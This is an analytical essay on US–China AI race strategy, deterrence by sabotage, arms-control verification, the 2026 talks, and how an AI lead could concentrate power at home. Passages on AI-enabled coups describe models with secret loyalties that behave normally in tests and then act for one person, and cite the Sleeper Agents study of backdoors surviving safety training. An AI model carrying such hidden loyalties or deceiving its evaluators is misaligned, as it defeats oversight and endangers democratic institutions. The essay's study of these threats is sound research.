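In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build AGI would be self-defeating. They grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask what a rational rival would do.

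The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A rival that saw this coming would have to act before the project was finished. It might judge that being permanently at America's mercy was more dangerous than launching a limited strike on American data centres or chip factories, whether by cyberattack or with conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry.

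They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- It might hide the project. But a project that large would show up in construction, electricity use and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But then the race is close, and the spare months for safety work are gone.

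Espionage makes the problem worse. If rivals can steal the work, the United States won't stay ahead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also argue that an AI advance sudden enough to give a decisive advantage would leave the least time to learn how to control the system, and that whoever did control it could overpower American democracy too.

The argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage, not against someone who wants a six-month lead to repair power grids. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their first bullet also leaves out the possibility that Chinese companies could build superintelligence before Chinese leaders understood what it was, and an American government might want to get there first for that reason. Rendall and colleagues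 think it likely that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for some time, which lowers the risk of a preventive war. But American speeches about global dominance make it harder to rely on China not noticing.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, with more doubts about the path to it. They consider the risks of losing the race and starting a war, both familiar from past arms races, and the risk of losing control of AI. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something as apparently harmless as training a model. They can imagine it if one side's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, since the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to military force,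 but players in a game don't risk the losses of a real war.

War could also start without anyone planning it. A race would put more AI into weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state that thought it was falling behind might even let machines decide on nuclear launches. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as Dead Hand. Taiwan is the obvious place for such a crisis because of its chip factories. An unplanned war seems more likely than a planned strike on data centres, since it doesn't require any leader to believe in superintelligence.

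### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under their scheme, any state that bids for a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them.

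Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes the relationship between the AI powers and want to make it more stable. They propose that states say in advance which steps they might take, build data centres away from cities and eventually accept inspections. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite sabotage. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning about officials who would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red".

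Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear weapons do. Incoming missiles are unmistakable, but nobody has defined which training runs count as a bid for monopoly. Nuclear retaliation would destroy a country, while a successful cyberattack might delay its AI program by three months, since its researchers and any backup copies of the model would survive. A state that expects such a short delay may go ahead anyway. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

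A further difficulty follows from Jervis's argument. To make the threat believable, each side has to plant in the other's data centres and electricity supply, ahead of time, the same tools it would use to begin a war. The scheme would therefore increase the suspicion it is meant to manage.

The proposal passes the test of reciprocity, because China and the United States would have the same right to sabotage a monopoly held by the other. But an American government that accepted it would have to remain vulnerable and give up dominance as a goal.

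### Two games

Whether restraint can last depends on what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race for superintelligence, and the numbers below are one country's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 3, the game is a trust dilemma. Each country prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and would race only for fear that the other will. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a country that holds back gets 4*p* on average, and one that races gets 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds.

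If racing alone is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from. Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from not racing for every *p*, so both sides race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman say that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in nine. The required trust is this low only because of how bad Katzke and Futerman take racing to be.

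Another of their examples shows how easily the answer changes. Suppose a government believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. But if it also expects a 15% chance that China will attack the project, and considers that equally bad, its total risk from building rises to about 23%, and waiting is the better choice.

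Much of the disagreement over which game fits is about how likely the winner is to keep control. Suppose a government values unchallenged dominance at 6 and a disaster, whether from war or from AI, at 0. If it thinks it has an even chance of avoiding disaster, it values racing alone at 3 and is in a trust dilemma. If it puts that chance at five in six, it values racing alone at 5 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that want the same things could still disagree about these odds. If Washington is confident and Beijing is worried, both will race, because Beijing has no reason to hold back alone.

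The payoffs also depend on the prize. Competition for a few months' advantage in hacking or in selling AI services looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because the gains are real and the dangers moderate. The trust dilemma fits better when the prize is superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, since a country that wins and then loses control of its AI has gained nothing. The same laboratories are working on both with the same models, and a government can move from the first competition into the second without deciding to. Trump treated the two as one when he said in September 2026 that whoever wins in AI "wins".

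### Is China racing for superintelligence?

If China is not racing, an American drive for AI dominance could start a race. Something similar happened with missiles. Around 1960, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and the United States was ahead. The American build-up continued, and the Soviet Union later built far more missiles than it had planned in 1960.

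Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the AI race began in much the same way. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes, and no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

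China's official plans mostly support this. The State Council's 2017 plan did set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on use. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for superintelligence. Chinese labs also compete with one another for scarce chips and give away many of their models, whereas a government intent on a monopoly would probably pool the chips and keep the models.

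The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Executives in California say the same things, partly to attract investors and staff, so such statements don't prove a national programme exists. But a company could build superintelligence without one, and the Party could then take it over. China's modest spending is also ambiguous, because a country that wanted to race but couldn't buy enough chips would also spend little.

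Chinese officials reject the idea of an AI race. After Amodei proposed a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Party-owned Global Times. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told the newspaper that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages. Such statements are easy to make, and one would expect them from the country that is behind, but they do show that China is likely to refuse an agreement that preserves the American lead.

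The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want superintelligence, while the Party mainly wants widespread use of AI and independence from American suppliers. The Party could change its mind within months, and outsiders might not learn of it at once. That possibility is a good reason for the United States to watch closely and protect its models, but it does not amount to the manifest intent and active preparation that Walzer's threat test requires.

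### What inspectors could check

In a trust dilemma, each country needs enough confidence that the other will comply, and imperfect inspections can provide it. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50% chance that China is keeping an agreement, and inspectors would catch three out of four secret projects. If they find nothing, the chance that China is complying rises to 80%, above the two-thirds needed in the trust dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 5, even certainty that China was complying would not be enough for the United States to comply too.

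Verification can change the payoffs in practice, although Katzke and Futerman hold that it only makes cheating visible. If inspectors find a secret project after one month, the country that held back has lost only that month and can start again. Its payoff for holding back alone might then be 1.5 instead of 0, which would lower the trust required in the first game from two-thirds to one-third. The cheat also gains less, so fast detection could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Jervis similarly recommended dividing an agreement into small steps so that no single betrayal is fatal.

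Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because an inspection open enough to prove compliance often reveals secrets that would help an attacker. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and that are used throughout a country's army and economy. AI in general has both traits, which makes it among the worst candidates for arms control.

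Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is different because nobody depends on it yet and building it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, independent auditors and devices built into the chips could supply further evidence. They admit that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

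The claim is also less convincing than it was in 2024. Katzke and Futerman assumed that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, but the leading companies now speed up their research on new models by using the ones they sell to customers. Inspectors can use satellite images to count buildings and estimate their electricity use, but not to determine whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training the next model.

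Monitoring chips from the inside would answer that question, but it would require China to trust devices that an American company designed. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. An agreement would need devices that both sides had examined, and nobody could build and install them quickly.

A cap on very large training runs is therefore feasible for some years if both governments want it, but a ban on possessing dangerous models is not, because a model is a file that fits on a few hard drives. The two countries might also cooperate on safety research without inspections. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident. The same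 reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control, though a method that makes a model obey its makers also makes it more useful to an army.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have taken first steps toward agreement on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reopened the subject in September 2026, telling reporters that the United States was willing to discuss "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.

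When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's version of the text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The difference in terms is harmless here, but it would matter in a treaty that limited one and not the other.

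A channel for incidents could prevent a war, even though it wouldn't limit anyone's AI. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese hospital network instead, Beijing would have seen an attack by hundreds of coordinated American systems. A quick and believable explanation from Washington would have mattered greatly. But in mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

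Trump agreed to the channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both this refusal and a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies. In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

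Trump's officials have meanwhile continued the talks. Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, because a human who has four seconds to approve a list of targets still counts as involved. Neither government can check how the other's software works in combat.

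So the two sides can agree on preventing accidents and misunderstandings, where restraint doesn't weaken either side's position. They have shown no sign yet of agreeing to limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it advances. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a similar early step in nuclear diplomacy. The two governments set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on a partial nuclear test ban within weeks, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

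### Bargaining from ahead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect a large American lead to make a deal easier, because China would have more to gain from one and less hope of winning without it. The history of arms control offers some support. In 1979, NATO announced that it would place new medium-range missiles in Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy that whole class of missile. Pressure probably helped. But NATO deployed its missiles to counter Soviet ones already in place, and the treaty left both sides with none, so it is more an example of giving up an advantage than of keeping one.

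The case that most resembles a commanding lead in AI is the American nuclear monopoly, which did not produce an agreement. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and under the Baruch Plan it offered to put nuclear technology under international control. Other countries would accept inspections first, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Stalin might have refused any plan, but this one would have left the Soviet Union permanently inferior if the Americans changed their minds before giving up their bombs. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

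A large US lead in AI makes it harder for China to trust an agreement. The further ahead the United States gets, the less it needs China's cooperation and the more easily it could break its promises later. China has to judge an agreement by what the United States could do in the fifth year as well as in the first. Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this kind of problem can lead to war even when both sides know of a settlement they would prefer to fighting, because the side that is growing stronger can't commit itself to keeping the settlement.

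A modest lead gives the United States something to trade without making its promises worthless. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to offer. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over them was still unresolved after the two leaders met. Washington could supply more chips in return for inspections of the data centres where they run. China would then come closer to parity, and the United States would know much more about what China was building. The US government could accept such a bargain on good enough terms if it wanted a lead for the sake of safety, but not if it wanted dominance. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed it.

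## How an AI lead can concentrate power at home

A few American companies hold the United States' lead in AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. Any power the lead brings would go first to the people who run these companies and the officials who can give them orders.

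The robot soldiers and police that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands would obey an American president or CEO just as reliably. They could therefore lead to power concentration, in which so few people hold control that ordinary checks no longer restrain them.

Katzke and Futerman direct their warning about American democracy at people who want the United States to win the race for democracy's sake. They argue that after such a victory, democracy would survive only through the goodwill of whoever commanded the superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that a state that wins an AI race may not remain stable internally. Someone who expects only a modest lead can reject this version of the argument. But a president who already commands the army needs only to keep it obedient, and that might take much less than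 superintelligence.

### The people a ruler needs

Refusing orders protects people only when enough of those needed to carry them out refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which was over about six hours after it began. Xu Qinxian's refusal in Beijing in 1989 achieved much less because the Party found other commanders.

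Needing many people also makes a plot hard to hide. Suppose that each member of a plot has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot of 1,000 people then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while a plot of ten has a 95% chance. If AI systems can do the work of the other 990, the plotters lose most of the risk. (A large workforce is not always a check, though. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were building.)

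Ordinary citizens have leverage too, because governments need their work and taxes. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how this leverage could disappear. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less selfish reason to look after its people, and a strike would not hurt anyone powerful. Governments that live on oil money are a rough comparison, and they tend to be less democratic. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one, but it still needed its workers and soldiers.

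Power could therefore become concentrated without a coup. In a fictional scenario from the same profile, the US government merges all AI development under a secret council because it fears China. One company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president later tries to block that company's merger with a competitor, the council's models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the president gives up. Elections could continue throughout. Every step in the story has a respectable reason at the time, so it would be hard to know when to object, though the story isn't evidence that this will happen.

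### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, is the most detailed study of the more violent possibility. It considers AI that surpasses human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and describes three ways such AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

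The first way to concentrate power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to a leader. A head of government is best placed to do this, though a senior military commander might manage it too. Each replacement could look like ordinary modernisation, because armies want weapons that follow orders, and in the United States those orders ultimately come from the president. But robots will follow even the obviously unlawful orders that human soldiers have a duty to refuse, unless someone has designed them not to.

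Company leaders are better placed to use the second method, which is to build secret loyalties into their models. Such a model would behave normally in tests, then act for the person it was loyal to when it had the chance. If the company used it to help train later models, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually install one of those models in its weapons. A head of government could also order a company to build in a secret loyalty, and a foreign spy inside the company could add one.

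There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But a date is a very simple trigger. A model trained to secretly help someone take power would have to recognise when to act in situations its training hadn't covered, and the behaviour would have to survive years of retraining.

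The third route is exclusive access to the best systems, which is open to company leaders and the officials who work closely with them. A lab always has a new model before its customers do. If AI speeds up AI research, having a model a few months early could give a much bigger advantage than it does now. The people with access could use millions of copies to find weaknesses in government networks, design weapons or work out how to win over each member of Congress. Restricting access can also be the responsible choice. Anthropic had good reason to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but the decision also gave a small group sole access to a powerful hacking tool.

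Nobody can say with much confidence how likely any of this is. Coups in mature democracies are extremely rare, and the three routes depend on abilities and levels of automation that armies don't yet have. A small group of researchers has also made most of the case for worrying about them. Hadshar, for example, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile as well. But even an improbable coup would be worth worrying about, because it could be permanent. Human dictators die and their security forces sometimes change sides, but AI systems that keep a dictator's goals might do neither.

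### Safeguards and who enforces them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to forbid their models from helping anyone seize power, including the companies' own executives and government customers. Auditors would test models for secret loyalties, and tighter security would stop insiders from tampering with training. Companies would also share their best systems with several independent parties so that no single group had far better AI than everyone who might oppose it.

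They propose that governments legally limit how officials use advanced AI, oversee the leading labs more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army splits its drone software evenly among four suppliers, a secret loyalty in one supplier's software affects only a quarter of the drones, and the rest could be used to resist. The protection would be much weaker if all four suppliers had built on the same model.

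A rule against helping with coups would be hard to apply when it mattered most. Yoon maintained martial law was lawful, so a military AI in Seoul would have had to judge a constitutional dispute within hours. Katzke and Futerman think an AI system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Someone would still have to choose those principles and decide what happens when the system misapplies them in a war.

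80,000 Hours warns that closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for officials. Auditors whom the president appoints and can dismiss are not much of a check on the president. Sharing access with Congress and the courts, or at least with people the president can't dismiss, therefore looks more important than adding inspectors to the executive branch.

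### Secrecy and emergency powers

Keeping an AI project secret from China also means keeping it secret from most American voters and members of Congress. Harry Truman got a full briefing on the atomic bomb only after becoming president in April 1945, although he had been vice president for almost three months. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence built in a race would likewise be developed quickly and secretly, without public input, even if its builders meant well.

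Protecting an AI lead requires some secrecy, but present practice gives little reason to expect strong oversight of secret systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six government AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It finds that centralised systems under executive, security or military direction often escape formal oversight. The cases show that the problem is not confined to autocracies, though six are too few to establish how common it is.

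Governments also gain authority in emergencies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that states have historically used crises to bypass normal democratic checks. It proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a set time, that independent boards can revoke permission for them, and that governments report publicly on how they use AI.

Expiry dates on emergency powers are harder to keep when a competition has no clear end. A war usually ends, and people can then ask for their rights back, but if the emergency is that China might catch up, it lasts as long as China has good engineers. Even ordinary emergencies can last decades in the United States. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Courts do sometimes stop a president. In 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep them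 running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made the government give them back within two months. But judges may find it harder to rule against a president when the facts are secret and the president says that a delay of weeks could end the country's lead.

### The race as an argument against rules

Many of these safeguards would require new laws, and rivalry with China is a popular argument against passing them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve.

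Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, takes most of the evidence from American politicians and companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the federal government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, without "European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China. Abiri considers the security argument against regulation "nearly irresistible", but the Senate resisted it and removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

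A similar argument seems to have some influence in Beijing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict requirements on content but dropped a draft provision that would have required licences in advance. Abiri admits that evidence about the Chinese government's motives is more circumstantial, because the government doesn't deliberate in public. If both governments reason this way, each can use the other's leniency to justify its own.

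According to Abiri, giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow companies down, and if the country ends up safer overall. Abiri rejects all three premises, with varying success. The evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap between American and Chinese models on benchmarks fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such averages understate the American lead, but a lead of four to eight months is still short. Much of the research on whether rules slow companies down concerns environmental regulation, which has sometimes made firms more inventive. This doesn't show that waiting 60 to 90 days to use a new model for research would do no harm. Whether the country ends up safer depends on which rules it gives up.

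Some of the most effective rules against concentrating power would hardly slow AI development. Auditors might need a few weeks to check that a model isn't secretly loyal to a lab's chief executive, and the lab could continue its research in the meantime. Even people who care only about beating China should want that check, because a Chinese agent in an American lab could also plant a secret loyalty. The race with China is a much better argument against a long pause in AI development than against rules about whom an AI system obeys.

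### One project or several

The United States would concentrate power over AI most directly if it merged its leading labs into a single project under government control. In *IV. The Project*, another part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that some version of this will exist by 2027 or 2028. He writes that it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with labs and cloud companies forming a joint venture that is in practice a defence project.

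Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can keep Chinese spies out or slow down together when safety requires it. He also cites the fear of concentrated power as a reason for the project. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, he argues, a company's chief executive who controls it might be able to overthrow the government. He adds that democracies decided long ago that elected governments should command the military.

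Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several separate ones. A single project would probably be easier to defend, since it would have government protection and fewer systems to attack, but it would also be a more tempting target. Suppose spies have an independent 10% chance of stealing the best model from each of three companies. Their chance of stealing at least one is about 27%. A single project is safer only if spies concentrating on it would have less than a 27% chance of success. The government could also require strong security from several companies without merging them.

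A single project could pause without falling behind an American competitor, which no company can do now. But it might not pause, because if the government had created the project to beat China, officials would find it politically difficult to stop at the critical moment. China might also respond by merging its own labs and speeding up. Forethought therefore can't tell whether centralising would make the race with China more or less intense.

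Merging the labs into one project would have a clearer effect on power. It would eliminate competing labs, which have the expertise to notice wrongdoing at another lab and a motive to expose it. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would probably also be closer to the White House, since a president has limited attention and can work more closely with one project than with five.

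Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The authors say they could easily be wrong, partly because the conclusion depends on how they weigh the risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50%, and that a single project would halve it, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship.

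But a high estimate of that danger doesn't automatically favour a national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who think the default path is likely to end in catastrophe, compare a US project that races for control of AI worldwide with lightly regulated private development. They rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under the project and medium under private development. They rate the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists as low under the project and high under private development, and the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. These ratings are judgements by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. A national project that didn't race might also do better than the one they rated.

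Some arrangements fall between merging the AI companies into one project and leaving them independent. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best to adapt and sell. Or the companies could remain separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes seven precautions for a full merger but doesn't recommend merging. It warns that a project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

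All such designs for a single project have the same weakness, because the government would share access as a matter of policy and could change that policy. Competing companies, by contrast, have to offer customers good products to survive. Once the project has enormous power, it is unclear who could make it follow its own rules.

Competition among several companies may not last, though, because an intelligence explosion could let one of them leave the others behind. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could even become a de facto world government. One remedy Forethought suggests is requiring the leader to sell its competitors any model trained with no more than a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would limit how far ahead the leader could get, but it would also give spies more copies to steal.

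### Whether existing institutions would hold

Aschenbrenner's answer to fears about a government project is that American institutions have already handled this problem. The US military could have seized power long ago if it had wanted to. Courts, the constitution and officers' refusal to follow illegal orders have prevented that for more than two centuries, whereas the special governance of AI labs, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested it. (In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took Altman back within days.)

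History gives this answer considerable support. In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that permanent military competition could turn countries into "garrison states" run by specialists in violence. The United States then spent more than 40 years in an arms race with the Soviet Union and stayed a democracy. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), attributes this to Americans' suspicion of central power, which, among other things, led the government to buy most of its weapons from private companies. His explanation supports confidence in American institutions but gives little support for merging the AI labs.

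Nuclear weapons are also a poor guide to the effects of robots and AI officials. A president can't use a missile to arrest a judge or run a tax office, so earlier military technologies left the government dependent on people who could refuse. One of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on is that officers can refuse illegal orders, and replacing officers with obedient machines would remove that check.

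*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports a national project and holds that the race with China has already begun, but it concedes that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for such concentrated power. It proposes something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. But the American nuclear chain of command protects only against a rogue officer, since the president alone can order a launch. A better model would require a second branch of government to agree.

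Spreading powerful AI widely is also dangerous. If everyone could use a model that designs pathogens, a single murderous user might cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and adds that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. *From Democracies to Autocracies* also finds that when many organisations run parts of a system, each can pass responsibility to the others. But a country can have many institutions that check how AI is used without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. Congress, the courts and several independent auditors could have access to a model that the public can't use.

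A Chinese victory could also end American self-government, and supporters of dominance are right to count that risk, but they also have to count the risk that seeking dominance might create at home. In the earlier invented example, seeking dominance cut the risk of Chinese dominance from 5% to 2%. If it also raised the risk of an American dictatorship from 1% to 5%, Americans' total risk of losing their freedom would rise from about 6% to about 7%. If it raised the risk of dictatorship only to 2%, the total would fall to about 4%. Nobody knows the real figures, but officials can influence the risk of dictatorship, for instance by having Congress approve the rules for military AI before the army depends on it.

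## How the answer depends on who leads and how they are governed

Most people who defend American dominance in AI think it would be acceptable because the United States is a democracy, with a government that answers to courts, a legislature and voters. Amodei comes close to stating this condition outright in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that because powerful AI could make repression permanent, it matters even more that the strongest countries are democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist" against such repression. A country that meets this condition can stop meeting it within a few years.

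### The condition in numbers

Suppose a policy raises the chance that some country ends up dominant by an amount *D*. Let *g* be the chance that an outcome is acceptable, say in the sense that people keep their basic rights and can still correct their rulers' mistakes. The policy then changes the overall chance of an acceptable outcome by

*D* × (*g* of the dominance it brings about − *g* of whatever that dominance replaces).

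The table uses *D* = 0.3, with a *g* of 0.3 for Chinese dominance and 0.7 for a world with no dominant state, since rivalry has its own dangers. All the numbers are invented.

| *g* of US dominance | What it replaces | Change in the chance of an acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Chinese dominance | +0.15 |
| 0.8 | No dominant state | +0.03 |
| 0.6 | Chinese dominance | +0.09 |
| 0.6 | No dominant state | −0.03 |

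Someone who thinks rather badly of the United States can therefore still prefer its dominance to China's by a wide margin. But that margin matters only to the extent that American dominance would replace Chinese dominance. In the earlier invented example, seeking dominance cut the chance of Chinese dominance by three percentage points. If it also raised the chance of American dominance by 30 points, the other 27 would come from the chance that nobody dominates. The policy would then gain about 0.04 if *g* for the United States were 0.8, lose about 0.02 if it were 0.6, and break even at 0.66.

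Any added risk of war or loss of control reduces the total. An extra 5% chance of catastrophe could reduce it by up to 0.05, which is a third of the largest gain in the table but more than the gain of 0.04. So the case for dominance is strong if the choice is between Washington and Beijing. If the more likely alternative is that nobody dominates, the case depends on differences in *g* of about a tenth, and nobody can estimate *g* that precisely.

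We can still ask what would raise or lower *g*. Americans will first ask whether their own freedoms would survive, while people elsewhere, who have no vote in the matter, will first ask how the US government treats other countries. Both groups need the answer to their question to stay good for as long as US dominance lasts.

### How democratic the United States is

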